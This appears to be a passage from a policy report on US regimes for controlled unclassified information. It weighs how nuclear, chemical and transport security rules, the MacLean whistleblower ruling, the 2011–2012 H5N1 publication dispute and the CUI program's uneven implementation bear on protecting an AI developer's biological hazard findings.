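A longer renewal has support from both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants a provision against government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House included an extension to 2035 and a definition of AI in its annual defence bill. The Senate had not started debating its version by early November, when 35 business associations asked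 Congress to keep the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which should end Paul's chairmanship.

Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group that shares threat information, told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed existing sharing much but may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He thought the Act's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add newer threats such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

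As with PCII, legal protection has not always been enough to win companies' trust. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that security concerns about CISA had set back the agency's program for automatically sharing threat indicators.

### What a CUI marking adds

PCII is a CUI Specified category, marked "SP-PCII" in a banner. The banner only signals protection that comes from the statute. If CAISI put it on biology transcripts that had never gone through the PCII program, the transcripts would not gain PCII protection against FOIA requests, lawsuits or regulators. A validated list of software flaws would remain exempt from FOIA even if an official forgot the banner.

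The developer's express statement has more legal effect than the banner because the 2002 Act makes the statement a condition of protection. If the statement is missing, the PCII office will normally give the developer 30 days to correct the mistake.

A CUI marking can still be useful evidence. A prosecutor could cite the marking to show that an employee who leaked the transcripts knew they were confidential. If CAISI promised before receiving the transcripts to handle them as CUI, the developer could cite that promise as an assurance of privacy under *Argus Leader*. But a marking that CAISI added months later would be weak evidence of what it had promised when the developer handed over the transcripts.

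## Nuclear, chemical and transport security information

Congress wrote the PCII statute to persuade companies to share information. Other statutes restrict unclassified information because someone could use it to build a weapon or attack a facility, a concern closer to the one about AI hazard findings. Such statutes cover nuclear, chemical and transport security information, each of which is now a CUI Specified category.

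### Nuclear information

Congress created Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) in 1981 by adding a section to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021), covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, security measures for those facilities and their material, and declassified weapon designs. Since 1983 the section has applied only to defence programmes.

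The Secretary of Energy may restrict this information only if its release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making it much more likely that someone will illegally produce a nuclear weapon or steal or sabotage nuclear material or facilities. The Secretary must use the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public. In judging the danger, the Secretary may consider how likely the harm would be if the information had never been available. The developer's biology exercise similarly compares how volunteers do with and without the model.

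The Energy Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022), leaves decisions about individual documents mainly to trained reviewers. Reviewers must pass a test, and pass it again after three years to keep the job. The rule exempts basic scientific research. Reviewers cannot control a document that is widely available to the public, but they can control the same facts in one that is not, such as an unpublished manual whose facts all came from a library.

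Most readers get "routine access" under the rule. To qualify, they must need the information for official duties or other government-authorised work and belong to a listed group, such as federal employees, contractors, state officials or members of an organisation with a formal research agreement. Some groups are open to foreign nationals, although the Secretary may add conditions for them.

Anyone else can apply in writing for "limited access". Applicants give their birthplace and citizenship, explain why they need the information, and certify that they understand the penalties. The deciding official must consider how likely the applicant is to pass the information to unauthorised people or use it illegally. Applicants should hear back within 30 days. Those granted access may not share the information with anyone. Such a procedure would suit a university virologist with no government connection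 who wanted to read the biology transcripts, but CUI Basic doesn't have one.

UCNI also has the heaviest penalties of the three regimes. The statute set a maximum civil penalty of $100,000 for each violation, and by 2022 the department had raised it to $278,786. Careless disclosure is enough for a civil penalty. Wilful violations are crimes under a separate part of the Atomic Energy Act, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to twenty for someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

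The rule applies to anyone who has access to UCNI or tries to get it, including private citizens. But UCNI must be "Government information", which the rule defines as facts or concepts that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce. A company that worked out the same facts independently could argue that its own notes were not UCNI. Much the same obstacle keeps the developer's original transcripts out of the CUI program.

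Congress treated commercial nuclear plants differently. Their security details can qualify as "Safeguards Information", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates under a neighbouring section of the Act. According to the U.S. Code, civil penalties for violating those regulations apply to "any person", whether or not they hold a commission licence.

### Chemical security information

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) comes from the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that required plants holding dangerous chemicals to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. Plants that the department considered high-risk then had to assess their own weaknesses and write security plans.

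The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) lists these assessments and plans as CVI, along with inspection records and the department's correspondence about them. The Secretary of Homeland Security can add similar information developed for chemical facility security.

A plant's own copy of its assessment is CVI, even though the plant wrote it. The duties also apply to anyone who receives information they know, or reasonably should know, is CVI. They must lock it in a safe or similar container when not using it, share it only with people who need to know it, and report any leak. On its face, the rule would apply to a journalist who received a plant's security plan from a source, although a fine for publishing it would probably lead to a First Amendment challenge.

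People have a need to know CVI if they require it for chemical security work that the department has approved, or to give legal or technical advice about that work. The department may require a background check and, for people outside the federal government, a signed nondisclosure agreement. It can also limit a document to named people.

CVI has more protection in court than PCII. Victims who sue over a disaster can use information in a PCII submission if they obtain it independently. In lawsuits unrelated to enforcing the chemical programme, nobody can access CVI without the Secretary's permission. Such a rule would appeal to an AI developer worried about lawsuits, but it could leave victims unable to prove that a company had known about a danger.

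A violation can lead to a civil penalty, though the CVI section gives no amount and lists no criminal penalty. The department can also order someone to retrieve leaked information or stop disclosing it.

### Transport security information

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is mainly responsible for Sensitive Security Information (SSI). The statute governing SSI, 49 USC 114(r), requires the agency to prohibit the disclosure of information from its security work if releasing it would harm transport security, reveal trade secrets or invade someone's privacy.

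The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) sorts SSI into 16 categories. They include airport security plans, vulnerability assessments, and the results of transport security research that the government has funded or approved. Security screeners' test scores and performance data from screening equipment are also SSI. A table of the objects a scanner missed would therefore be protected even if it gave no instructions for smuggling them, because a terrorist could use it to choose a method.

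The rule directly binds airports, airlines, shipping companies and many others in the transport industry, and their current and former employees. It also covers people doing approved research. People need a reason connected with transport security or their official duties to see the information, and the agency may require a background check. The rule is less clear about whether it binds someone who receives a leak, because it mostly covers people with a recognised need to know. As with CVI, violators face civil penalties and orders to retrieve the information or stop disclosing it.

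### How they differ from CUI Basic

| | UCNI | CVI | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Atomic Energy Act, 42 USC 2168 | 6 USC 621 and following sections, especially 623 | 49 USC 114(r) |
| Information covered | Design and security of defence nuclear facilities; formerly classified weapon designs | Chemical plants' vulnerability assessments, security plans and related records | Transport security plans, vulnerabilities, test results and research |
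| Private holders | Bound, but only for government information | Bound, including for documents they wrote themselves | Bound if they belong to a listed group or have a need to know |
| Access | Need to know and membership of a listed group, or a written application | Need to know; optional background check and nondisclosure agreement | Need to know; optional background check |
| Civil penalties | Up to $278,786 for each violation (2022 figure) | Yes, with orders to retrieve information or stop disclosure | Yes, with orders to retrieve information or stop disclosure |
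| Criminal penalties | Up to 2 years in prison, or 20 with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | None in the CVI section | None in the SSI rule |

CUI Basic lacks most of these features. Without an agreement, CAISI can only encourage a state laboratory to protect the developer's table. Under a regime like CVI, the laboratory would have a legal duty to protect the table as soon as it realised the table was protected information. The government could fine the laboratory for publishing the table and order it to take down the published copy.

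The nuclear, chemical and transport rules also let officials check whether a reader is trustworthy, which the CUI rule does not provide for. The reasons for control differ too, since CAISI would have to justify protecting its copy of the transcripts as business information, while officials applying the UCNI statute ask whether disclosure would make a catastrophe more likely.

### The chemical security intrusion of January 2024

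The Department of Homeland Security collected CVI through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), a set of online applications run by CISA. On 23 January 2024 an attacker broke in through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device for logging in to a network remotely. According to SC Media, the attacker used a flaw that Ivanti had not known about in time to fix.

CISA noticed suspicious activity on 26 January. Its investigators found that the attacker had installed a web shell, a program for running commands and writing files on a hacked machine, and used it several times over two days. They found no sign that the attacker had moved beyond the Ivanti device or copied data out of CSAT, according to the CISA advisory that Security Affairs quoted.

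However, the investigators could not rule out that the attacker had seen the records. In a letter to the companies involved, CISA (2024) listed what might have been exposed:

- "Top-Screen" surveys, the first questionnaires in which plants reported their chemicals;
- assessments of the plants' vulnerabilities;
- site security plans;
- personal details that plants had submitted so that the government could check people for links to terrorism; and
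- CSAT user accounts.

An attacker could combine these records to learn where a dangerous chemical was, how the plant guarded it and which weaknesses the plant had found. A second letter, to individuals, added that the accounts of people authorised to handle CVI might have been exposed. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reported that CISA had found no evidence of stolen passwords but advised account holders to change any password they had reused elsewhere.

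CISA sent both letters on 20 June, almost five months after it discovered the intrusion. Journalists had first reported the intrusion in March, and CISA had then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. A plant manager who relied on the letters would not have known until June that outsiders might have the plant's security plan.

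By the time of the break-in, the chemical programme had no legal authority, because Congress had let it expire on 28 July 2023. CISA could no longer make plants report their chemicals or admit inspectors, but it still had the records it had collected. The secrecy rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but someone accused of leaking CVI could argue that the department lost the power to impose penalties under it when the programme lapsed. Since CUI control can end when the underlying law no longer requires it, a holder might also have questioned whether old assessments were still CUI.

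Even CVI's strict rules on safes, need to know and background checks did not prevent the intrusion, because they are aimed at authorised readers and careless holders rather than outside attackers. The government had also made CSAT an attractive target by gathering many plants' weaknesses in one place. CAISI could avoid creating a similar collection by reading the most dangerous transcripts on the developer's premises and keeping only a summary.

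A developer that did hand over its transcripts could ask CAISI to promise in the agreement to report any suspected break-in within days and, if the testing programme ended, to return or destroy the transcripts as far as federal records law allows. Prompt notice would be less useful for biology than for chemical security, because a developer cannot make leaked biological instructions harmless, whereas a chemical plant can move its chemicals or change its guards' routines after a breach.

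### The air marshal's case

Robert MacLean became a federal air marshal in 2001, protecting passenger flights from hijackers. In July 2003 the government warned that al Qaeda was planning suicide hijackings, possibly before the end of the summer, and TSA briefed every air marshal on the plot. A few days later the agency sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August.

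MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous and illegal, because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the office of the department's inspector general, which investigates misconduct, and an agent there told him nothing could be done. So he told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. The story caused an outcry in Congress, and TSA restored the missions within 24 hours.

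The agency discovered that MacLean was the source when it investigated a television appearance he made in disguise in 2004, in which colleagues recognised his voice. It fired him in April 2006 for disclosing SSI. TSA had not marked the text message as SSI when it sent it, and did not formally designate it as SSI until August 2006. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in 2008, reasoning that the agency was applying rules that already existed in 2003.

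MacLean argued that he was a whistleblower. Federal law forbids agencies from punishing employees for revealing what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking or of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The protection does not cover a disclosure "specifically prohibited by law", or information that an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The government argued that both the SSI regulation and the statute behind it prohibited MacLean's disclosure.

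In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Chief Justice John Roberts first noted that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, including once in the sentence at issue, but had used only the word "law" in the exception. The Court inferred that Congress had left out regulations on purpose. Roberts also reasoned that, because the other exception in the sentence required the President to act, it would be odd if an ordinary agency could create an exception under this one.

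He also reasoned that Congress had protected whistleblowers because it did not trust agencies to police themselves. If regulations counted, an agency could escape the whistleblower statute by prohibiting whistleblowing in a regulation.

The government suggested two narrower readings: "law" should include regulations with the force of law, or at least those that Congress had expressly told an agency to write. The Court rejected the first reading because Congress had distinguished so clearly between laws and regulations. The government could not find a single example of anyone using "law" in the second sense.

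The majority held that the SSI statute itself did not prohibit anything, because it only required TSA to write regulations and gave the agency a good deal of discretion over what to restrict. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed that a regulation alone was not "law" but dissented because, in her view, Congress had prohibited these disclosures by ordering the agency to ban them.

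The government warned that the result would make the protection of SSI depend on the personal judgement of 60,000 TSA employees. Roberts agreed that the concern was legitimate but said Congress or the President would have to address it. MacLean's case then returned to the board that hears federal employment disputes, which still had to decide whether he had met the other conditions for protection.

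### What staff may disclose

The CUI rule is also a regulation, so under *MacLean* it cannot by itself remove a federal employee's whistleblower protection. Obama's 2010 order probably cannot either. It is an executive order, but it sets up a system for handling information and does not specifically require any information to be kept secret. Whether the employee is protected depends on the law behind the CUI category.

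Suppose a CAISI employee told a reporter that the agency had tested the developer's model months earlier and missed the biological danger. If the employee revealed no company secrets, *MacLean* would strongly support a claim of whistleblower protection, even if CAISI had marked its record of the test as CUI.

Giving the reporter the transcripts would be far riskier. Congress itself enacted the prohibition in the Trade Secrets Act, so CAISI could argue that the law "specifically prohibited" the disclosure. An agency could make a similar argument under the PCII statute.

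It is less clear how *MacLean* applies to UCNI. The UCNI statute names particular subjects, unlike the SSI statute, but it too restricts disclosure by directing an official to write regulations. An Energy Department employee could rely on the majority's reasoning in *MacLean*, and the department could reply that Congress had left it much less discretion. Anyone drafting a comparable statute for AI findings would have to decide whether to put the prohibition in the statute itself.

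Disclosing AI findings could do more harm than MacLean's message, which became useless to terrorists once the missions resumed. The biology transcripts are themselves evidence of a serious danger to public health, so if only a regulation prohibited their disclosure, an employee who published them in full could claim protection from dismissal, even though a summary would have warned the public just as well.

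Employees can avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. The law protects these reports even when a statute prohibits public disclosure. Some employees still go to the press, which may be because they expect these offices not to act. MacLean did so after an agent in the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's office told him nothing could be done.

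The protection stops an agency from firing or demoting an employee, but it is not a general defence against prosecution. It covers only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so the developer's safety engineers and the state laboratory's scientists would need to look to other laws for protection.

### Which regime the biological finding resembles

The transcripts most resemble UCNI. Both could help someone make a weapon, and the UCNI test would fit the biological finding well if it covered biological weapons instead of nuclear ones. An official could compare what novices achieved with and without the model, then decide whether releasing the transcripts would make an attack significantly more likely. The official would have to use the minimum restrictions needed, so the warning would stay public.

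The two cases are less alike in where the information came from. American nuclear weapon designs came from government programmes, and UCNI covers some of what the government later declassified. Much of biology has always been public, and the developer produced its transcripts without government help. A biological version of UCNI that kept the "Government information" requirement would protect CAISI's copy of the transcripts but leave the developer's originals uncontrolled.

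A weapon design also stays secret longer than the transcripts might. If the developer released the model without improving its safeguards, anyone could ask the same questions and get similar answers, so controlling the transcripts would achieve little.

CVI better matches how the finding came about, since a private company studies a hazard in its own operations and gives the government the results. CVI rules also cover the company's own copy, so similar rules would cover the developer's originals. But the law required chemical plants to write their assessments, while the developer volunteered its finding. If developers knew that federal restrictions would apply to their research, they might do less of it or avoid writing down the results.

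The table of scores is closer to the test results that SSI protects. The SSI rule could apply to some AI findings today. It covers anyone who has prepared a vulnerability assessment that they will provide to the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Transportation in support of a federal security program. If the developer tested whether its model could help people get weapons past airport scanners, and wrote up the results for such a program, it would probably have to protect its own copy, just as the government would have to protect the one it received.

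## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 the US government wanted journals to publish the conclusions of two bird flu papers but withhold the methods, which the government would share only with people who needed them. CAISI might want to handle the developer's transcripts in roughly the same way. The government did not classify anything, and it dropped the plan within four months.

Both papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal, by February 2013. The virus did not pass easily between people, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus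 Medical Center in Rotterdam each found genetic changes that let a form of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams but did not realise that the results could be misused until the teams had submitted their papers, Kawaoka's to *Nature* and Fouchier's to *Science*.

### The recommendation to withhold the methods

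The government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that could do both good and harm. In November 2011 the board agreed unanimously that neither paper should be published in full, according to its acting chair at the time (Keim, 2012, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). Members were divided on the alternative, but a majority supported publishing redacted versions that would give the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

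CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported that NIH announced the recommendation on 20 December. It was only a request, because neither the board nor the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, had any authority over the journals. HHS had once before tried and failed to persuade a journal not to publish a paper that raised security concerns.

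The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the full details to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need for them. The journals' editors would consider leaving out the details only if flu researchers could get them some other way, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). Both research teams reluctantly accepted the plan, but the government still lacked a system for sharing the withheld details.

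### Why the board changed its mind

In February 2012 experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva called for full publication. The researchers then revised their papers, and HHS reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

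Part of the explanation is that most members now thought the papers were less dangerous. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Members had also seen new evidence that knowing about the mutations could help health officials track the virus in the wild. They worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information.

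A classified briefing from intelligence officials also influenced the vote. Keim said it gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. The briefing was at the Secret level, but the supporting evidence was more highly classified. Keim told a Senate hearing that members "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

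The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper still contained directly usable information, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of it soon. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the process had been biased towards finding a way out of a difficult situation. Keim conceded that the main witnesses were the researchers themselves, who wanted their work published, but said the board had questioned them hard.

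The lack of a sharing system was a separate reason for the reversal. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said officials told the board that "various legal and security impediments" made it impossible to share the details with only some people, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). That seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and nothing. Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

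NSABB's own account is milder, recording that officials had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring one. Both versions could be true. HHS eventually rejected restricted access as infeasible for these two papers, but according to KFF, a health policy organisation, an NIH official was still describing work on a secure mechanism in May 2012.

The missing system's effect on the result is unclear. Keim did not list it among the reasons he gave the Senate. It may have made no difference to Kawaoka's paper, which every member was willing to publish. But three changed votes would have produced a tie on Fouchier's, and some members of the majority might have preferred restricted access if the government had been able to offer it. Even the members who voted to publish urged the government to build such a system for future cases.

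### What stood in the way

Export controls were the clearest legal obstacle. American export rules cover technical information about some dangerous pathogens but exempt basic research that scientists share openly. When the two teams agreed to limit access to their work, they lost the exemption. Foreign experts at the March meeting could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments issued special licences, and had to return their paper copies afterwards.

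The American export rules therefore made restricted sharing harder than publication. Kawaoka could publish his methods without an export licence, but once he had agreed to withhold them, he might need one to send them to a trusted laboratory abroad. Even within the United States, a foreign scientist at a university might have needed a licence to read a colleague's withheld paper.

Fouchier also had to satisfy the Dutch government, which kept its export controls after the Americans had accepted publication. He told NPR in April that he could not send *Science* his revised manuscript, because an American journal would have a First Amendment right to print it as soon as he formally submitted it. He argued that his work was basic research and therefore exempt. The Dutch government later gave him an export licence, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center. An American system for restricted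 access could not have settled this dispute, since Dutch law governed what he could send out of the Netherlands.

Other countries also had an interest in the results. Under a WHO agreement, countries that supply flu virus samples can expect to share in the benefits of research on them. Some might have seen restricted access as a breach of that agreement and stopped sending samples. Many of the health officials who could use the findings worked in places where H5N1 was already circulating, and a system limited to Americans would have excluded them.

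Nobody had worked out how to choose who would receive the withheld methods. The Congressional Research Service listed other unsettled questions, including who would store the information, how officials would assess researchers who asked for it later, and what penalty would stop recipients from passing it on. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, raised the questions of who would decide on access and who would watch for leaks. A recipient who used the methods in a new experiment would want to publish the results, which could reveal the methods.

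The government already approves researchers who work with certain dangerous pathogens, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that a similar process could decide who read restricted papers. However, it is easier to control who handles a virus in a laboratory than to enforce a promise not to discuss what one has read. Scientists also exchange unpublished results at conferences, so some details may spread before anyone considers restricting them.

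FOIA's role in the failure is harder to assess. The board's statements and the Congressional Research Service's account do not name it as a reason, though it could have been one of the legal impediments Imperiale mentioned. It would have caused difficulties for any system run by NIH, because the agency's copies of the withheld methods would have been subject to FOIA requests. Without classification, NIH could not have relied on Exemption 1, and Exemption 4 would have been a poor fit for academic papers whose authors had been trying to publish them. NIH could have left the details with the two teams and told them which requests for access to grant, but it would then have had little control over what happened next.

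### National Security Decision Directive 189

Long-standing presidential policy also discouraged restrictions short of classification. *National Security Decision Directive 189*, which President Reagan signed on 21 September 1985, covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

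Under the directive, the results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify them when national security requires control. Agencies may not otherwise restrict how researchers conduct or report this work unless a statute allows it. HHS did not clearly break this policy in 2011, because it asked the authors and journals to leave out the methods but did not order them to.

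The directive appears to still be in force. The Defense Department told its agencies to follow it in 2008 (Aftergood 2008) and again in 2010, in a memo that described classification as "the only appropriate mechanism" for control (FAS). The Congressional Research Service called the directive current policy in 2013. A presidential directive does not lapse when the president leaves office, and Obama's 2010 order on CUI did not revoke this one. But the two policies fit together awkwardly, and the National Academies wrote that the introduction of CUI "has blurred the lines".

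How far the directive limits CUI markings on AI findings depends on who did the research.

University researchers with federal money have the strongest protection. If a university laboratory ran the novice biology exercise on a federal grant and planned to publish the results, an agency could not use a CUI marking to stop publication unless a statute, such as an export control law, allowed the restriction. An Office of Management and Budget policy would not be enough, because the directive makes an exception only for statutes. The agency could probably still mark its own copy of the transcripts if it had a CUI authority, since that would not prevent the university from publishing.

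An agency could avoid much of this problem by setting publication limits before the work began, because research under such limits might no longer count as fundamental. The Department of Homeland Security already did something similar in 2012, when its contracts for life science research typically let it object to publication, an official told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. But the researchers could lose their exemption from export controls, and some universities refuse funding that requires government review before publication.

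Company staff mostly fall outside the directive. The developer paid for its own exercise, so the research was not federally funded, and testing a product before release is closer to industrial development than to fundamental research. A company that an agency paid to do basic research for publication would have a better argument that the directive covers its staff. Aftergood described the 2008 Defense Department policy as a response to restrictions on research in both academia and industry.

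Agency evaluators are the least clear case. CAISI's tests are federally funded, it is part of an institute with its own laboratories, and it has published some of its results. A general study by its scientists of how to measure uplift might well be fundamental research. A test of an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement probably would not be, because scientists do not ordinarily share such results. In any case, the directive seems aimed at protecting researchers from government restrictions, and an agency generally decides what its own employees publish as official work.

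### What the CUI rule would have changed

The CUI regulation came four years too late for the bird flu papers. If it had been in force, HHS could have restricted the withheld methods to a list of named scientists, including foreign ones, because pandemic preparation is a lawful government purpose. In its November 2012 report, NSABB complained that decisions on distribution were "binary", a choice between open publication and something like classification. CUI was meant for information that falls between the two.

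HHS would still have needed a legal authority for the marking. The CUI Registry has no biosecurity category, and the methods were hardly business secrets. Export control would have fit best, since the decision to withhold the methods had brought them under export control rules. But foreign readers would then still have needed the licences that slowed the March meeting.

The rule also would not have applied to most of the copies. The originals were in Wisconsin and Rotterdam, and the journals had copies. A research grant would not normally turn a scientist's own data into information held for the government, so the authors and editors could still have published unless another law or an agreement stopped them. *Nature*'s editors concluded afterward that they would not again consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers, but *Science*'s editors supported an international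 system for sharing such details with people who needed them.

If the authors had cooperated and an agency had agreed to run the system, the CUI rule could have helped HHS get the methods to American health laboratories fairly quickly. It would have done much less for laboratories in the countries where the virus was spreading, and it would not have resolved Fouchier's dispute with the Dutch government.

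The AI developer is in an easier position in one way, because it does not want to publish its transcripts and no journal has a copy. But its confidential research never qualified for the exemption that Kawaoka and Fouchier lost, so any export controls on the transcripts would apply from the start.

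## How federal agencies have carried out the CUI program

The CUI rule will protect the developer's transcripts only if the agency holding them has implemented the rule. By September 2024, nearly eight years after the rule took effect, half of federal agencies had finished a policy for implementing it, including the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to.

### Progress since 2016

ISOO reports to the President on how agencies are carrying out the program. Its early reports dealt largely with preparation. In its report on fiscal year 2018, ISOO (2019) found significant progress but noted that many agencies had not sent the Office of Management and Budget an estimate of their costs for the program. In 2020 ISOO gave agencies until the end of that year to issue a CUI policy and until the end of 2021 to secure their premises and computer systems.

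Most agencies missed the CUI program's deadlines. ISOO (2024) found that 40 of 81 agencies had finished their policy in fiscal year 2023. A year later, 50% of 82 agencies had done so, or about one more agency, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). About 51% had finished their physical safeguards, and 41% had finished securing their computers. Nearly all the rest said the work was under way.

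Four small agencies made up the 5% that ISOO called non-compliant. Two had not started implementing the program, and two, including the Office of Special Counsel, did not report. A CAISI employee might take a whistleblower complaint to that office, along with controlled records.

ISOO attributes the delay to the pandemic, which closed offices just as agencies were meant to be writing their policies, and to a National Security Council review that began in June 2022. Many agencies slowed down or stopped to wait for the result of the review, which might have revised or replaced Obama's 2010 order but produced no new policy.

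For AI hazard findings, a few departments matter much more than the average. The table shows what the agencies most likely to hold such findings told ISOO at the end of September 2024. The dates are the agencies' own targets, and some agencies may have finished since.

| Agency | CUI policy | Physical safeguards | Computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (includes CAISI) | Complete | Complete | Complete |
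| Defense (includes the NSA) | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Homeland Security (runs the PCII program) | Complete | Complete | No date given |
| Energy | Complete | Complete | January 2027 |
| Health and Human Services | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2026 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | December 2026 | Complete | December 2027 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | December 2029 | Complete | December 2029 |
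| National Archives (includes ISOO) | January 2026 | Complete | January 2026 |

Commerce, Defense and Justice were the only cabinet departments to report all three tasks complete. This is reassuring for a developer dealing with CAISI, which is part of Commerce, but less so if CAISI wants advice on the biology transcripts from Health and Human Services, which had finished none of the three. The National Archives, which runs the program, had not finished its own policy.

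### What "complete" leaves out

Agencies report their own progress on the CUI program, and ISOO has had trouble with self-reported figures before. When it asked agencies in three consecutive years what they spent on security clearance investigations, the total fell from $1.5 billion to $714 million and then to about $300 million. ISOO thought it more likely that agencies were counting differently each year than that spending had fallen that much, and called the process "useless". An agency is less likely to be wrong about whether it has issued a policy, but it can issue a policy long before anyone follows it.

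The Energy Department reported its CUI policy as complete in September 2024, but its clean-up contractor UCOR planned to keep using the old "Official Use Only" marking for most purposes until September 2026. UCOR required staff to start marking formal documents sent to the department as CUI immediately.

ISOO's 2024 report gives no error rate for CUI markings and no totals for employees trained in CUI, old markings retired or cases of misuse. ISOO did inspect five agencies' classified programs in 2024, and it found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 documents it read, most often a missing list of sources. It also looked at the Commerce Department's training and some of its classification guides. But these checks covered classified information, so they offer little evidence of how well the department would mark an unclassified AI finding.

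The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in a 2023 audit that parts of the department had not made sure that documents and emails carried the required CUI markings, or that employees and contractors had completed their training. The following year, the department reported that it had completed all three of ISOO's measures. That does not contradict the audit, because none of the measures tests whether people mark documents correctly.

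### The audit of ISOO

The inspector general of the National Archives hired an accounting firm, Williams Adley, to examine ISOO's work between January 2021 and June 2023. The auditors interviewed ISOO's staff, reviewed its documents and tested its internal controls. They did not visit other agencies or check whether anyone was protecting CUI properly.

According to NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Information Security Oversight Office* (2024), much of ISOO's work depended on institutional memory. The office had no written procedure for collecting data from agencies or for deciding which agencies the CUI program covered. The 2010 order does not list the agencies, so ISOO has to identify them itself, and its percentages would leave out any agency it overlooked.

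The regulation gives ISOO twelve duties under the CUI program. The auditors found that ISOO had not actively performed, or had not fully documented, six of them:

- It had not convened the CUI Advisory Council, through which agencies advise it on policy, since June 2022.
- It could not document that it approved new categories in good time.
- It could not document timely review of agencies' CUI policies.
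- It had not updated the Registry's change log since September 2022.
- It had little to show for its guidance on how agencies should inspect themselves.
- It could not document that it dealt promptly with disputes and complaints.

Some of these are failures of record-keeping, and the work may still have been done. An office can resolve a complaint without filing proof. The lack of new entries in the change log is also ambiguous, since ISOO might have had nothing to add. The suspension of the council's meetings is harder to excuse, though ISOO said it had stopped them to take part in the White House review.

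Two of the six would matter to the developer. The Commerce Department might ask ISOO for a provisional AI category, but ISOO could not show how quickly it handled such requests. The developer might also take a complaint about CAISI's markings to ISOO, which could not show how quickly it handled complaints either.

ISOO's managers blamed a shortage of resources and the White House review. NARA OIG accepted that the review had made ISOO's job harder, because some agencies resisted oversight until they knew the review's outcome. ISOO had expected a new CUI order in 2024, but it never came.

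The auditors made six recommendations. Two were for ISOO to base its data collection on written procedures, named staff and a full list of agencies. A third was for a written method of monitoring classified programs. In the other three, which were about CUI, the auditors recommended written procedures and timelines, a record of who was responsible for reviewing the work, and a plan for measuring and overseeing the program's performance.

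ISOO's managers broadly agreed and offered no formal comments. The inspector general gave them 30 days to supply a plan with dates. ISOO has since described a new risk-based method for choosing which classified programs to inspect and a standard inspection procedure, which partly address the third recommendation. It has not described an equivalent for CUI. However, most of the recommendations call for internal documents that ISOO could complete without publishing them, so its annual reports and notices cannot show how many recommendations it has carried out.

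### What ISOO can do to an agency

To supervise an agency, ISOO reviews and approves its CUI policy, requires an annual report, can inspect the agency on site, and considers complaints from people inside or outside government. If ISOO finds a violation, it notifies the agency's head or senior CUI official, who is supposed to correct it. It can also recommend changes to the President through the national security adviser.

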